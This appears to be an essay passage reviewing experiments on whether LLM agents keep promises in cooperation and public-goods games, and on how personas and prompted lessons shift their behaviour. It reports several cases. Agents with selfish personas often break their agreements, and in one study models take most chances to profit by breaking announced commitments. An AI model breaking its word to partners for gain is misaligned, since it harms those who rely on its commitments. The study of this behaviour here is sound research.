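The strongest support for an inherited norm comes from the GPT-4 agents that met a new student every round. Their instructions never told them to make, keep or break an agreement. The cooperative agents consistently kept their agreements, and the fair ones usually did. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), the preprint of this experiment, adds that fair agents broke agreements mostly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome, as people might. Simulations with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini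 1.5 Pro produced similar behaviour.

However, selfish agents running on the same GPT-4 model, with only a different persona in the prompt, often broke their promises. The cooperative agents may have kept their word only because they were told to help their partner, in which case they would have cooperated without a promise.

Madmoun and Lahlou provide further evidence that text can make agents less cooperative. Before the public goods game with punishment, some agents played shorter games in which defection made sense, and another model wrote strategic lessons from the results. Agents that received these lessons earned 27 percent less than agents that had played no earlier games. When the researchers replaced the lessons with bland advice, such as to consider the options carefully, average earnings rose from 153.6 to 251.1 tokens. They found pessimism about cooperation in 62 percent of the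 reasoning they examined from agents given the strategic lessons, and in under 5 percent from agents given the bland advice. The experiment shows how easily a prompt can change expectations, but it doesn't test whether a prompt can override a commitment, because these agents had made no promises.

Shi and colleagues tested commitments in single-round games where the prompt told models to maximize their payoff. Models took 73 percent of the opportunities to profit by breaking an announced commitment when doing so did not harm the group, but only 38 percent when it did. A pure payoff maximizer would not distinguish between the two, so the models may have shown some restraint despite the instruction. But the opportunities came from different games, some of which were harder for the models.

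The researchers argue that models that depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own promises too. Vanberg's experiment with switched partners gives a reason to doubt this, because people felt much less bound by a promise somebody else had made. The difference may be smaller for a language model, which usually knows about its earlier promise only because the text is in its prompt. Still, a model that chooses its own announcement can announce what it already intends to do.

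People also keep their word more reliably in some settings than in others, so an agent's sensitivity to its prompt does not settle the argument. A better test would keep the persona, payoffs and length of the conversation the same and vary only whether the agent may make a promise. The Amsterdam experiment made this comparison with students, who cooperated much more often when they could make promises. If agents that will never meet again showed a similar gap, it would be hard to attribute to friendly conversation.

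The evidence so far suggests that models have learned to treat a promise as a reason to act, but that their assigned role strongly affects how much weight they give it. This makes it harder for agents that share a resource to recognise which others are reliable. Fishers can learn over the years which of their neighbours are reliable, but an operator can change an agent's instructions between harvests without the other agents seeing it.
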